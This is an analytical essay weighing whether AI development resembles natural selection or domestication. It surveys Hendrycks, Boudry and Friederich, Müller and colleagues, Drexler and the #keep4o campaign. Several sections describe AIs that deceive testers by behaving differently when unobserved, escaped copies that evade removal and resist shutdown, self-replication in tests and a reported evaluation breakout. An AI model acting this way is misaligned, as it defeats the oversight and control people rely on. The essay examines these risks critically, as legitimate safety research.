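Berglas then imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers that no longer answer to people. One accidentally loses interest in paperclips and reverts to merely existing. It saves the resources that the others spend on paperclips, so it gradually displaces them. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person might keep it upright for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

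The first part of this repeats the confusion Tooby and Cosmides described between evolution's results and an agent's aims. Commenters on the essay observed that people commit suicide, sacrifice themselves for strangers and take vows of celibacy. Berglas replied that such behaviour is rare. Stretching "existence" to cover such behaviour, perhaps by counting a celibate priest's hope of eternal life, would make the goal too broad to predict anything. One commenter noted that people can build an AI that completes a task and then shuts down.

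The story about the paperclip makers is a better argument. The standard objection, which another commenter made, is that a paperclip maximiser can copy any survival strategy without changing its values. It will use all its resources to expand if that eventually leads to more paperclips. A third commenter doubted that an AI that has to divide its resources between power and paperclips could keep up with one that seeks only power. The answer depends partly on patience, as it does for traders in markets. A paperclip maximiser that would wait a million years for a few more paperclips can put all its resources into expansion in the meantime.

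But if competition never ends, it may never be safe for the maximiser to start making paperclips. Suppose it spends 1% of its resources on them each generation, while its rival spends nothing on such goals. The maximiser's resources relative to its rival's will halve about every 69 generations. If it never spends anything, it will keep its share but won't make any paperclips. This is the best version of Berglas's argument. It applies only to goals that use up resources without helping the agent compete, and only where rivals remain and resources are limited. Curiosity about weapons or a love of building spacecraft might not put an agent at a disadvantage.

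Selection also takes time. One commenter wrote that if we met an AI that had already crossed the universe, we could assume that evolutionary pressure had shaped it. A newly built AI has no such history and might want almost anything. Another commenter replied that an AI could speed up selection by releasing many slightly different copies of itself, or by testing variants in simulation. But a paperclip maximiser that understood the danger of doing this would have a strong reason not to. It would also have a reason to destroy competitors while they were weak, and a few days' head start might be enough.

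The pencil comparison depends on the assumption that existence is the only stable goal. One commenter suggested that an agent's values might instead drift until it acquired some that led it to prevent further drift. An agent that wanted paperclips and had become very good at protecting that goal would then keep wanting them. Berglas answered that constant competition would still favour existence as a goal. Others pointed out that nobody knows how to build an AI with perfectly stable goals, and that a precise set of values might be incompatible with the adaptation that survival requires. So the outcome again depends on how much an agent must give up to keep its goal stable.

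### The claim that selection favours intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends a more careful position, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce one. It predicts that selection will favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake, along with keeping options open and understanding the world better. It doesn't predict that these agents will be kind to people.

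Part of the argument is that keeping a goal takes effort as an agent's understanding of the world changes. The everyday concept of a paperclip is clear enough for people, but an agent that thinks about the universe in terms we can't imagine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into those terms. It would also have to go on caring about paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident of its training. A rival that didn't have to do this could put the effort into expansion.

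The essay's other main argument is that intelligence is useful almost everywhere, while a shell or claws help only in some circumstances. It also cites human history as evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has contributed to abstract mathematics and rockets.

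Human goals can survive large changes in understanding. Physics students learn that matter is very different from what they had imagined, yet few of them stop enjoying music or sex. But losing a belief in God can transform what someone wants from life. Changes in understanding seem to disrupt some goals but not others, and it isn't obvious whether they would disrupt a goal of making paperclips.

Valuing intelligence also raises a translation problem, because an agent that wants to become more intelligent needs a standard for judging which changes count, and that standard could become outdated or go wrong. Valuing intelligence for its own sake can even be a handicap. Suppose an agent must either spend another century on mathematics or build a defence against an approaching rival. An agent that values intelligence only as a means will build the defence when that's more useful, whereas one that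 values intelligence above all may choose the mathematics. As Bostrom notes, agents have no general reason to seek cognitive improvements that don't help them. The young sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has stopped swimming and attached itself permanently to a suitable rock.

A commenter on the essay argued that simple agents might beat intelligent ones. Ants, for example, thrive because they suit their surroundings, even though biological evolution is slow. Small programs could copy themselves using very few resources, mutate quickly and take useful code from one another, so huge numbers of them might overwhelm a few very intelligent agents through speed and variety. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of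 ants, but we still can't eliminate many bacteria and viruses we want gone. If fast copiers did win, they might have no motives at all, which would be a problem for both the motive claim and the claim about intelligence.

The essay treats lock-in as the best objection. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't have to outcompete every possible rival forever if it could win once and then prevent new rivals from arising. It would be a singleton, and competition between agents would stop. The essay responds that even a singleton would have to repair itself, watch for unexpected threats and control its own descendants, all of which require intelligence. But that only makes intelligence useful to the singleton, which could go on improving its mind for billions of years just to protect its paperclips.

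## Are AI systems naturally selected or bred by people?

Whether selection favours self-perpetuating motives depends on what determines which variants get copied. A wolf that attacks people who come near its den may raise more cubs, but a dog that attacks its owner will probably have no puppies, because the owner won't breed from it. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, yet they favour opposite temperaments. In breeding, also called domestication, people choose the criteria and control which variants reproduce, whereas blind selection depends on the environment and nobody chooses the criteria.

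AI companies release some models, abandon others and base new ones on those that did well. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether this is breeding or natural selection. If it's breeding, an AI can spread without wanting to, as Labradors have. If it's natural selection, or is turning into it, the selection argument applies to AI much as it applies to wolves.

### Hendrycks's case for natural selection

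The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, combines two claims: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become the dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions:

- AIs vary, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
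- New AIs resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses older designs, data and training environments.
- People copy, imitate and keep some AIs more than others.

This shows only that selection will happen. To predict what it will favour, Hendrycks looks at competition. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better. Or suppose a firm can easily switch off one AI, while another is so entangled in its operations that switching it off would be very costly. The entangled one will tend to last longer, even if it has no wish to survive.

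Competition can also push the people in charge to oversee AI less. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose to one that doesn't. In a war, commanders might see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy, but certain defeat if they don't. Hendrycks thinks similar pressures have already made AI harder to oversee. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They understand much less about the neural networks that have since replaced such programs.

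Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of altruism would protect people. AIs would share far more information with one another than with people, so selection for helping relatives would make them favour their own kind. Returning favours makes sense only while people have something AIs need. Competition between groups could make AIs cooperate with one another against people.

His definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. An AI behaves selfishly, in his sense, if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends. He counts an AI as selfish if it does a job well and leaves people unemployed. By that standard, a bookkeeping program could be selfish even if it shut down whenever anyone asked. To establish that AIs will deceive people or resist being switched off, he needs to show that doing so would help them spread under the conditions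 they face.

Hendrycks also predicts "fitness convergence", a version of the motive claim. AIs that can edit their own values might start to value fitness directly, and he expects those AIs to outcompete any that value something else. But agents with other goals can sometimes copy a fitness maximiser's strategy, and in the economists' models, a visible commitment to something other than fitness can be an advantage. He doesn't explain why these exceptions wouldn't apply to AI.

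Hendrycks doubts that any single remedy is reliable, so he recommends using several at once. Developers could train an AI to weigh rival moral theories in a simulated parliament. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and use automated tools to look for deception inside neural networks. A coalition of AIs could restrain any AI that tried to seize power, though the coalition might also turn against people. Hendrycks also wants governments and companies to cooperate to reduce the competition itself. He opposes giving AIs rights in the next several decades because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread.

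### The reply that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, given by Lewontin's conditions, includes breeding, but the expectation of selfishness comes from the narrower one, blind selection in the wild. Many breeds of dog, by contrast, are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating.

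On this account, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But the viciousness would come from what the breeders wanted, and a different breeder could select against it.

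To show that natural selection comes in degrees, Boudry and Friederich use the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He treats each evolving population as a point in a space. Its position depends on how closely it resembles the clearest cases of natural selection along several dimensions. Examples include:

- how accurately the population's members are copied
- whether only specialised parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do in animals
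- whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success
- how far success depends on an individual's own qualities instead of luck

Some populations are near the edge. An empire can grow at its rivals' expense without having anything that clearly counts as offspring. Most computer viruses multiply but have no source of variation. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from the clearest cases, mainly because of these differences:

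| Dimension | Clearest biological cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from rivals, as companies borrow one another's ideas |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation | Often engineers who partly foresee the effects |
| Selection | By the environment | By developers, customers and regulators |

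The first three differences don't make AI evolution less dangerous. Bacteria get genes from distant relatives, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an AI might do something similar by working out which abilities it needs to survive and then finding code that provides them. Borrowing and foresight could therefore speed up adaptation. The case for domestication depends on the last row, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important.

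### Does competition take the choice away from breeders?

Hendrycks anticipated this reply in an appendix, where he argues that people who seem to be in control often have to select whatever keeps them competitive. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A company might prefer a cautious AI, but if cautious AIs lose customers, the company will have to sell something else or go out of business.

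Boudry and Friederich respond that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, partly because of strict regulation.

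Hendrycks also cites aviation, but to argue for regulating AI. American deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades, under an agency that approves aircraft designs before they enter service. He warns that regulators learned many of their rules from crashes, which would be a terrible way to learn about powerful AI. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline because they bear the risk themselves, whereas a company that buys a dangerous AI might profit while other people bear most of the harm. Competition will therefore favour safe AI only if the people who choose it can recognise the danger and have a reason to avoid it.

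An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also hide the danger by behaving well during tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular because the AI would already have to be selfish to want to deceive its breeders. But selection always needs some initial variation, so if a few AIs happen to deceive their breeders, selection can make them more common.

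Suppose developers test 1,000 variants, of which 900 are obedient, 90 openly disobey and 10 disobey only when nobody is watching. The test removes the 90 and leaves the 10. If breaking rules in secret makes those 10 variants 5% more successful with customers, they will equal the obedient ones in number after about 92 generations. But their advantage disappears if developers catch 5% of them each generation.

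Boudry and Friederich make a better point when they say that gradual evolution of this kind would give developers many chances to notice and respond. They don't rule out a catastrophe caused by a single deceptive AI, but they wouldn't attribute it to natural selection.

They also concede that domestication could end. Animals that escape and breed without human control go feral, and an AI could do the same by copying itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree that if such AIs varied and competed for computing power or money over many generations, selection would probably favour self-preservation and dominance, and they expect these AIs would resist being switched off.

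An AI could also escape human control and then plan its own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would be blind selection, since a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to leave its design to trial and error. This seems right for one AI with no rivals. If there were several, each could plan its successors carefully but could not control how fast the others grew. Selection could then still act among them, as it does among companies, many of which go bankrupt even though they plan their products.

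### Breeding for intelligence

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The paper discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that experiments with self-copying programs such as Tierra show that ecosystems reliably produce cheating and parasitism.

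They accept that breeding is safer, but think it could fail because of what people want from AI. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have mostly selected for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect farmers' control over the animals' reproduction. But developers want AI to become more intelligent, and intelligence could help it deceive people and escape.

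Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance; somebody would have to program that desire, or it would have to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. He later condensed the essay into a commentary, which the journal published in July 2026.

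Both comparisons have problems. Dog breeders did select for controllability, often by getting rid of dogs that bit. Chess programs have improved only at chess, which wouldn't help them escape human control. An AI that companies select for writing software and persuading customers would acquire skills more useful for escaping. It might still have no desire to escape, but the harm to people would be greater if it did.

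The disagreement is about how two traits change together. Animal breeders calculate this with a version of the breeder's equation:

change in controllability = V × (selection for controllability) + C × (selection for ability)

Here V is the heritable variation in controllability, and C measures how closely inherited differences in ability and controllability go together. C is negative if more capable variants tend to be harder to control. Suppose V is 1, and developers select for ability with a strength of 2 and for controllability with a strength of 0.5.

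| Link between the traits (C) | Effect of selecting for controllability | Effect of selecting for ability | Total change in controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

In the last case, controllability falls even though developers are selecting for it. They could reverse this by caring more about control or by weakening the link between the traits. AI developers have an advantage over dog breeders because they can retrain a hard-to-control model instead of waiting for a more controllable one to appear. Boudry treats C as roughly zero, and Müller and colleagues think it's negative, but neither side has measured it.

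Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's finding that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well models do what people intend. Rinehart thinks competition has encouraged companies to develop better alignment tools. The finding supports the case for domestication, but the scores measure only how models behave during tests.

That limitation is central to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's July 2026 answer, *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", so people will have to judge it by its behaviour without fully understanding its internal workings. Testing could easily miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 independent tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters.

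In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts most of this and points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. His paper with Friederich had already mentioned that such ignorance is risky, since potato breeders have sometimes accidentally produced poisonous varieties. Selecting by appearance is therefore still breeding, but the breeders can get something they didn't want.

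Boudry also denies that current AI deceives anyone for its own benefit. False eyes on a moth's wings help it survive and pass on the genes for them. He argues that a language model gains nothing similar by misleading a user, since its future copies don't depend on whether the user is misled. But if users keep the models that mislead them in the ways they like most, and companies build the next models from those, a model's successors do depend partly on how it misleads users. People would still be breeding the models, but for a trait they hadn't noticed.

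### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that people who talk of breeding assume a central authority. Companies release some models with open weights, so anyone can download, copy and change the numbers that determine how those models behave. In passages Boudry quotes, they argue that this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers.

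Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dogs without any central plan. He thinks a variety of breeders should make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish, just as different tastes in dogs have produced both poodles and huskies. If criminals select an AI for theft, he blames their intentions rather than blind evolution.

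This distinction matters for the selection argument, even though the victims are harmed either way. Criminals copy a program that helps them steal, and it would disappear if they all lost interest, so it doesn't need to value its own continuation to spread. Breeding also explains the program's traits better than the idea that programs are selfish. Boudry and Friederich make the same argument about cocker spaniels. It's simpler to say that people like floppy ears than to say that the dogs' genes produce floppy ears to manipulate people into copying them.

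Variety in breeders' aims gives less protection if the breeders share a preference. Investors, game designers and criminals may all want an AI that keeps working despite interruptions. Each might keep the versions that are hardest to stop, even if none of them wants an AI that resists its owner. This resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. Much of the selection among open-weight models may be of this kind, which falls between deliberate breeding and blind selection.

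Müller and colleagues think some research is already moving closer to an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version and tests the result. Over time, the agents get better at modifying themselves. The variation is largely automatic, but Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have successors, so the selection is still a form of breeding.

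### What happens after an escape

Imperfect control also removes the AIs that are easiest to catch and leaves the rest to multiply, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues therefore want control over AI reproduction to be central and complete.

Suppose a million copies of a program have escaped, and ten of them have an inherited ability to hide. Each time defenders search for the program, they delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones.

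| Searches completed | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |

After three searches, most of the remaining copies are probably good at hiding, but only about two remain. If nothing multiplies between searches, a few more searches will probably remove them all. But if each surviving copy makes nine more between searches, the hidden type grows fivefold every round while the ordinary type shrinks to a tenth of its previous size. Imperfect control can therefore succeed, but it fails when the types best at evading it can replace their losses. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, points out that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox.

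Boudry accepts this reasoning and expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. But he predicts an arms race, not the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts and prey. People would also have obedient AIs to help them hunt the feral ones.

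The history of malware is weaker evidence than it seems. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so they don't evolve on their own. People write new ones, and defenders usually have time to respond. An AI that could rewrite itself might adapt much faster. Boudry also acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, although he thinks obedient AIs would make it harder for feral AIs to drive us to extinction. An arms race can also do enormous harm even if neither side wins.

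A reader of the essay added that escaped AI would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs keep some of the traits people bred into their ancestors and are much less hostile to people than wolves are. An AI descended from obedient models might similarly start out fairly friendly. How long it stayed friendly would depend on how fast it evolved and whether friendliness helped it spread.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions to do so. They agree that these systems didn't evolve this ability, but think it could lead to an ecosystem. A reader of Boudry's later essay raised another case, from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader thought this had erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. It was a failure of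 containment, but an ecosystem also requires escaped agents to keep copying themselves and pass on the differences that help them do so.

### Measuring the change

By July 2026, the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all accept that selection can act on software. They also agree that AIs competing and reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and that AI can do harm even under human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

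They still disagree about how much to do before there is clear evidence of danger. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that people should plan for the worst when society could collapse. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. That is a reason to compare the harm each measure would do, and a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do much less harm than a ban on open-weight models.

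Regulators would also need to know when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an assessment that looks for five properties:

- the system can start new copies or instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging models
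- rewards, market success or the ability to avoid detection affect which versions continue
- it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

They would require developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier version each agent came from. They would also forbid agents from acquiring computing power or releasing themselves without supervision, and require developers to test whether they can still shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

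This list is useful, but many ordinary AI agents have several of these properties, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each would be too much. One possible measure, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of unauthorised copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If that number were 0.8, an outbreak of 1,000 copies would produce about 4,000 more and then die out. If it were 1.2, the 38th round of copying alone would produce more than a million. The number could rise over time if the copies evolved to avoid removal.

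If cautious models kept losing customers to reckless ones of similar price and ability, that would support Hendrycks's view of competition. If developers selected for both ability and obedience, but each generation was harder to shut down in tests it couldn't recognise as tests, Müller and colleagues would be right about the conflict between these two goals. If people modified open-weight models for many unrelated purposes and most of the results became harder to stop, Boudry would be wrong to expect variety to prevent this.

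The most direct test of whether an AI is domesticated is what happens when people stop wanting it. If its owners stop paying for the computers it runs on and nobody else chooses to run it, a domesticated AI will disappear, while a feral one will find another way to keep running.

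## Where does the comparison between AI systems and replicators break down?

AI has no neat equivalent of a gene or an organism. A wolf cub gets its genes from two parents all at once, but a chatbot's answer depends on a file of numbers, a running copy of that file, the character its developers gave it, the software around it, the research behind it and the company that runs it. People copy some of these exactly, some loosely and some hardly at all. The result of selection, whether by people or by the environment, depends on which of these things pass on their differences.

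### What counts as a copy?

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the closest thing AI has to a genome. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and developers make variants by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material). *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. It counts fine-tuning as reproduction, along with distillation (training a new model to imitate an older one) and training each new generation. It counts changes to a model's architecture or training data as mutations.

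Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated models did, so weights meet the heredity condition. But siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child, because the mutations were fast and directed. For example, if several developers turn the same general model into a medical chatbot, the chatbots may have more in common with one another than with the original. This is odd by biological standards, because random mutation has the opposite effect. If a bacterium's two daughters each acquire ten random mutations, they differ from their mother in ten places and from each other in about twenty.

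*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats instances, the running copies of an AI model, as the individuals in its model of selection. They bring in money and attention, which can lead to more instances, and 25 to 120 AI generations pass for every human one. But instances generally don't pass on individual differences as they multiply. Those with the same weights start out identical, and whatever one learns during a task usually disappears afterwards unless somebody saves it or trains on it.

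*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a larger unit, an active system with a model, tools, memory and a budget. Copying the weights adds to this population only if it leads to another active system that can help add more. By that standard, a stored model doesn't count as a member, just as wolf DNA in a freezer doesn't count as a wolf. The software around a model can also outlast it, since a company can replace the model in a coding agent and keep the agent's instructions, tools and records.

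A persona, the recognisable character a model shows its users, can also outlast the model's weights. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it wrote that users' comments about the model's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers can pass a character on loosely, as birds pass on songs, by describing it in a new model's instructions or training the model on examples of it.

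Design methods spread most widely, because researchers publish them and competitors adopt them. The transformer, a neural-network design, came to underlie the leading language models this way. Methods vary, and later ones inherit earlier improvements, but they have no motives. Companies have something closer to motives, since their managers usually want to stay in business. But a successful company normally grows instead of producing offspring that resemble it.

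| Unit | How copying happens | Where differences come from | Do differences pass on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exactly, as a file | Further training | Yes |
| Running instance | Someone starts another from the same weights | Events during a task | Rarely |
| Persona | Loosely, through instructions and training data | Developers' choices and users' reactions | Partly |
| Agent software | Exactly, as code | Edits by people or AI | Yes |
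| Design method | Through papers and shared code | Research | Yes, even to unrelated systems |
| Company | Seldom | Decisions and hiring | Mostly within the same company |

In AI, instances act, but most of what passes to successors is in the weights. Suppose an instance keeps a customer talking for an hour to avoid being shut down. The instance lasts longer, but if this behavior makes the model expensive or annoying, the company will run fewer copies of it. Selection among weights would then work against an instance's self-preservation, just as selection among bee genes works against a worker that won't risk its life for the hive.

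### Exact copies and deliberate changes

Selection needs differences between copies, and exact copying produces none. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. Selection can still change the mix of several different models, but only until the fastest-growing one takes over. If none of the original models had a self-perpetuating motive, exact copying would never produce one. This weakens the selection argument, except where such a motive already exists, because exact copying would then preserve it indefinitely.

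Digital copying also nearly removes the constraint of the error threshold. By Eigen's formula, a model with a trillion weights that multiplied twice as fast as its rivals would need fewer than about one copying error per 1.4 trillion weights to stay below the threshold, even if every error mattered. Animal cells can't copy that accurately, but a computer can, by checking a short digital fingerprint of each copy and repeating any copy that fails.

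Changes to AI systems are usually deliberate. If one random mutation in a thousand is an improvement, blind variation needs about a thousand attempts to find one, while an engineer whose ideas work one time in ten needs about ten. Design therefore speeds up adaptation, but towards whatever the designer wants. It makes self-perpetuating motives more likely only if designers want them or fail to notice them.

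Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, doubts that natural selection can explain much about current AI. He argues that several of the usual conditions for selection are missing or scarce, including large populations of variants, a regular source of truly novel variation, and life cycles that end in death. His argument applies better to the handful of leading models than to the models on Hugging Face, which include a large population of variants, even if few are very novel.

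### Inheriting what others have learned

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built at work, but inheritance of such acquired traits, which biologists call "Lamarckian", is normal in AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Lamarckian evolution with Darwinian evolution, in which only the lineages' shares of the population change, and with evolution that agents direct themselves.

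Learning can spread a behaviour much faster than selection. If 1% of a population has a new behaviour that gives them a 5% advantage per generation, selection alone takes about 94 generations to spread it to half the population. If a fifth of those without the behaviour instead learn it each generation and pass it on, it reaches half the population in just over three generations.

Acquired traits make change faster, but they weaken the selection argument's step about replacement, because the old lineage can survive by adopting its rival's behaviour. It might also adopt the rival's motives, or it might copy only the useful techniques, as in the strategy-stealing argument.

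AI systems can also inherit parts from unrelated systems. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler (2025) points out that bats will never share the wings that birds evolved, whereas a research team can immediately adopt another team's invention. This borrowing speeds up adaptation and separates useful features from the systems that first had them. In bacteria, a harmful gene can spread because it sits in the same cell as a very useful one. But if an AI model that resists shutdown also writes unusually good code, developers could copy the training method that produced the good code and leave the resistance behind. They might still pass on the resistance if they trained a new model on the old one's outputs and didn't notice what else the new model was learning.

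### Few models and no natural lifespan

Chance matters more in small populations. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a single variant with a 5% advantage has a 9.5% chance of eventually taking over a population of 1,000, compared with 0.1% if it had no advantage. In a population of ten, the chances are about 15% with the advantage and 10% without it. Selection among ten leading models would therefore be hard to distinguish from luck, and one executive's decision could outweigh it. This makes the selection argument a poor guide to the next few leading models, though it could still predict well what happens among millions of variants.

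AI also has no natural lifespan. Unlike an annual plant, a model doesn't have to die to leave successors, and a company can stop running it and start it again decades later. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An AI that expected to run again would have less reason to resist being switched off.

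AI systems don't die, which removes one source of turnover, but they are still subject to selection. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that adaptations can accumulate without populations or reproduction, so a model that its developers keep updating might adapt much as Pando, the clonal aspen colony, does. But unless the model also grew, it would still lose share to anything that multiplied.

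An AI also lacks the animal's division between a mortal body and the genes it carries. Its weights store the heritable information and also produce its thinking when a computer runs them. Anything that changes how a model thinks can therefore pass straight to its copies, which speeds up selection. An AI could also preserve its whole mind by copying itself, whereas a salmon can preserve only its genes.

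### Drexler's case against built-in survival drives

Drexler's essay starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". In biology, selection acts on whole organisms, and every living thing descends from an unbroken chain of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Abilities such as sight and memory evolved because they helped. In AI development, people select different things for different reasons:

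- weights that reduce errors on training tasks
- architectures that learn efficiently
- training methods that reliably produce useful systems
- datasets that lead to the behaviour developers want

None of these criteria is the survival of an individual system. Drexler therefore expects AI to work on the tasks people give it without a drive to keep itself going. An application may start dozens of models for one short job, and it's unclear which of them would be the "self" to preserve. Boudry draws on the same idea to argue that the goals people program into AI are narrow and depend on context, unlike an animal's drives.

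Language models learn from the writing of people who wanted to live, so they can imitate that desire. Drexler thinks developers can change this learned behaviour more easily than they could change a basic drive. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media has.

He renamed the essay *The Resource Frame* in January 2026 and added a list of things he doesn't claim. He accepts that AI can pursue goals, and that the arguments for instrumental self-preservation are correct for a system that actually acts on final goals. He denies only that survival drives emerge by default. He also argues that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous, while he has to show only that some designs won't.

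That may be a fair reply to someone who thinks all intelligence leads to a desire for power. It's a weaker reply to the selection argument, according to which harmless designs can exist but others will replace them. Drexler's own principle also applies beyond training. Customers and companies decide which finished models to keep running, so a trait can help a model last even if survival was never a training objective.

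### When people keep an AI going

The campaign to save GPT-4o shows how this can happen. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, 641 days after its release. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

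*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. In a smaller sample, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts. Other users had built the model into their work. Three days before the model's final retirement, the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset."

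The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the weights so that people could keep the model without the company having to run it. Developers can still use two versions, but OpenAI plans to shut these down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions will be shut down along with the models they came from, whereas grown wolves can outlive their mother.

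The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and its warmth influenced later models. GPT-4o need not have wanted either result. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. A company that keeps the models whose removal draws the loudest protests would be selecting for user attachment, whether or not it meant to.

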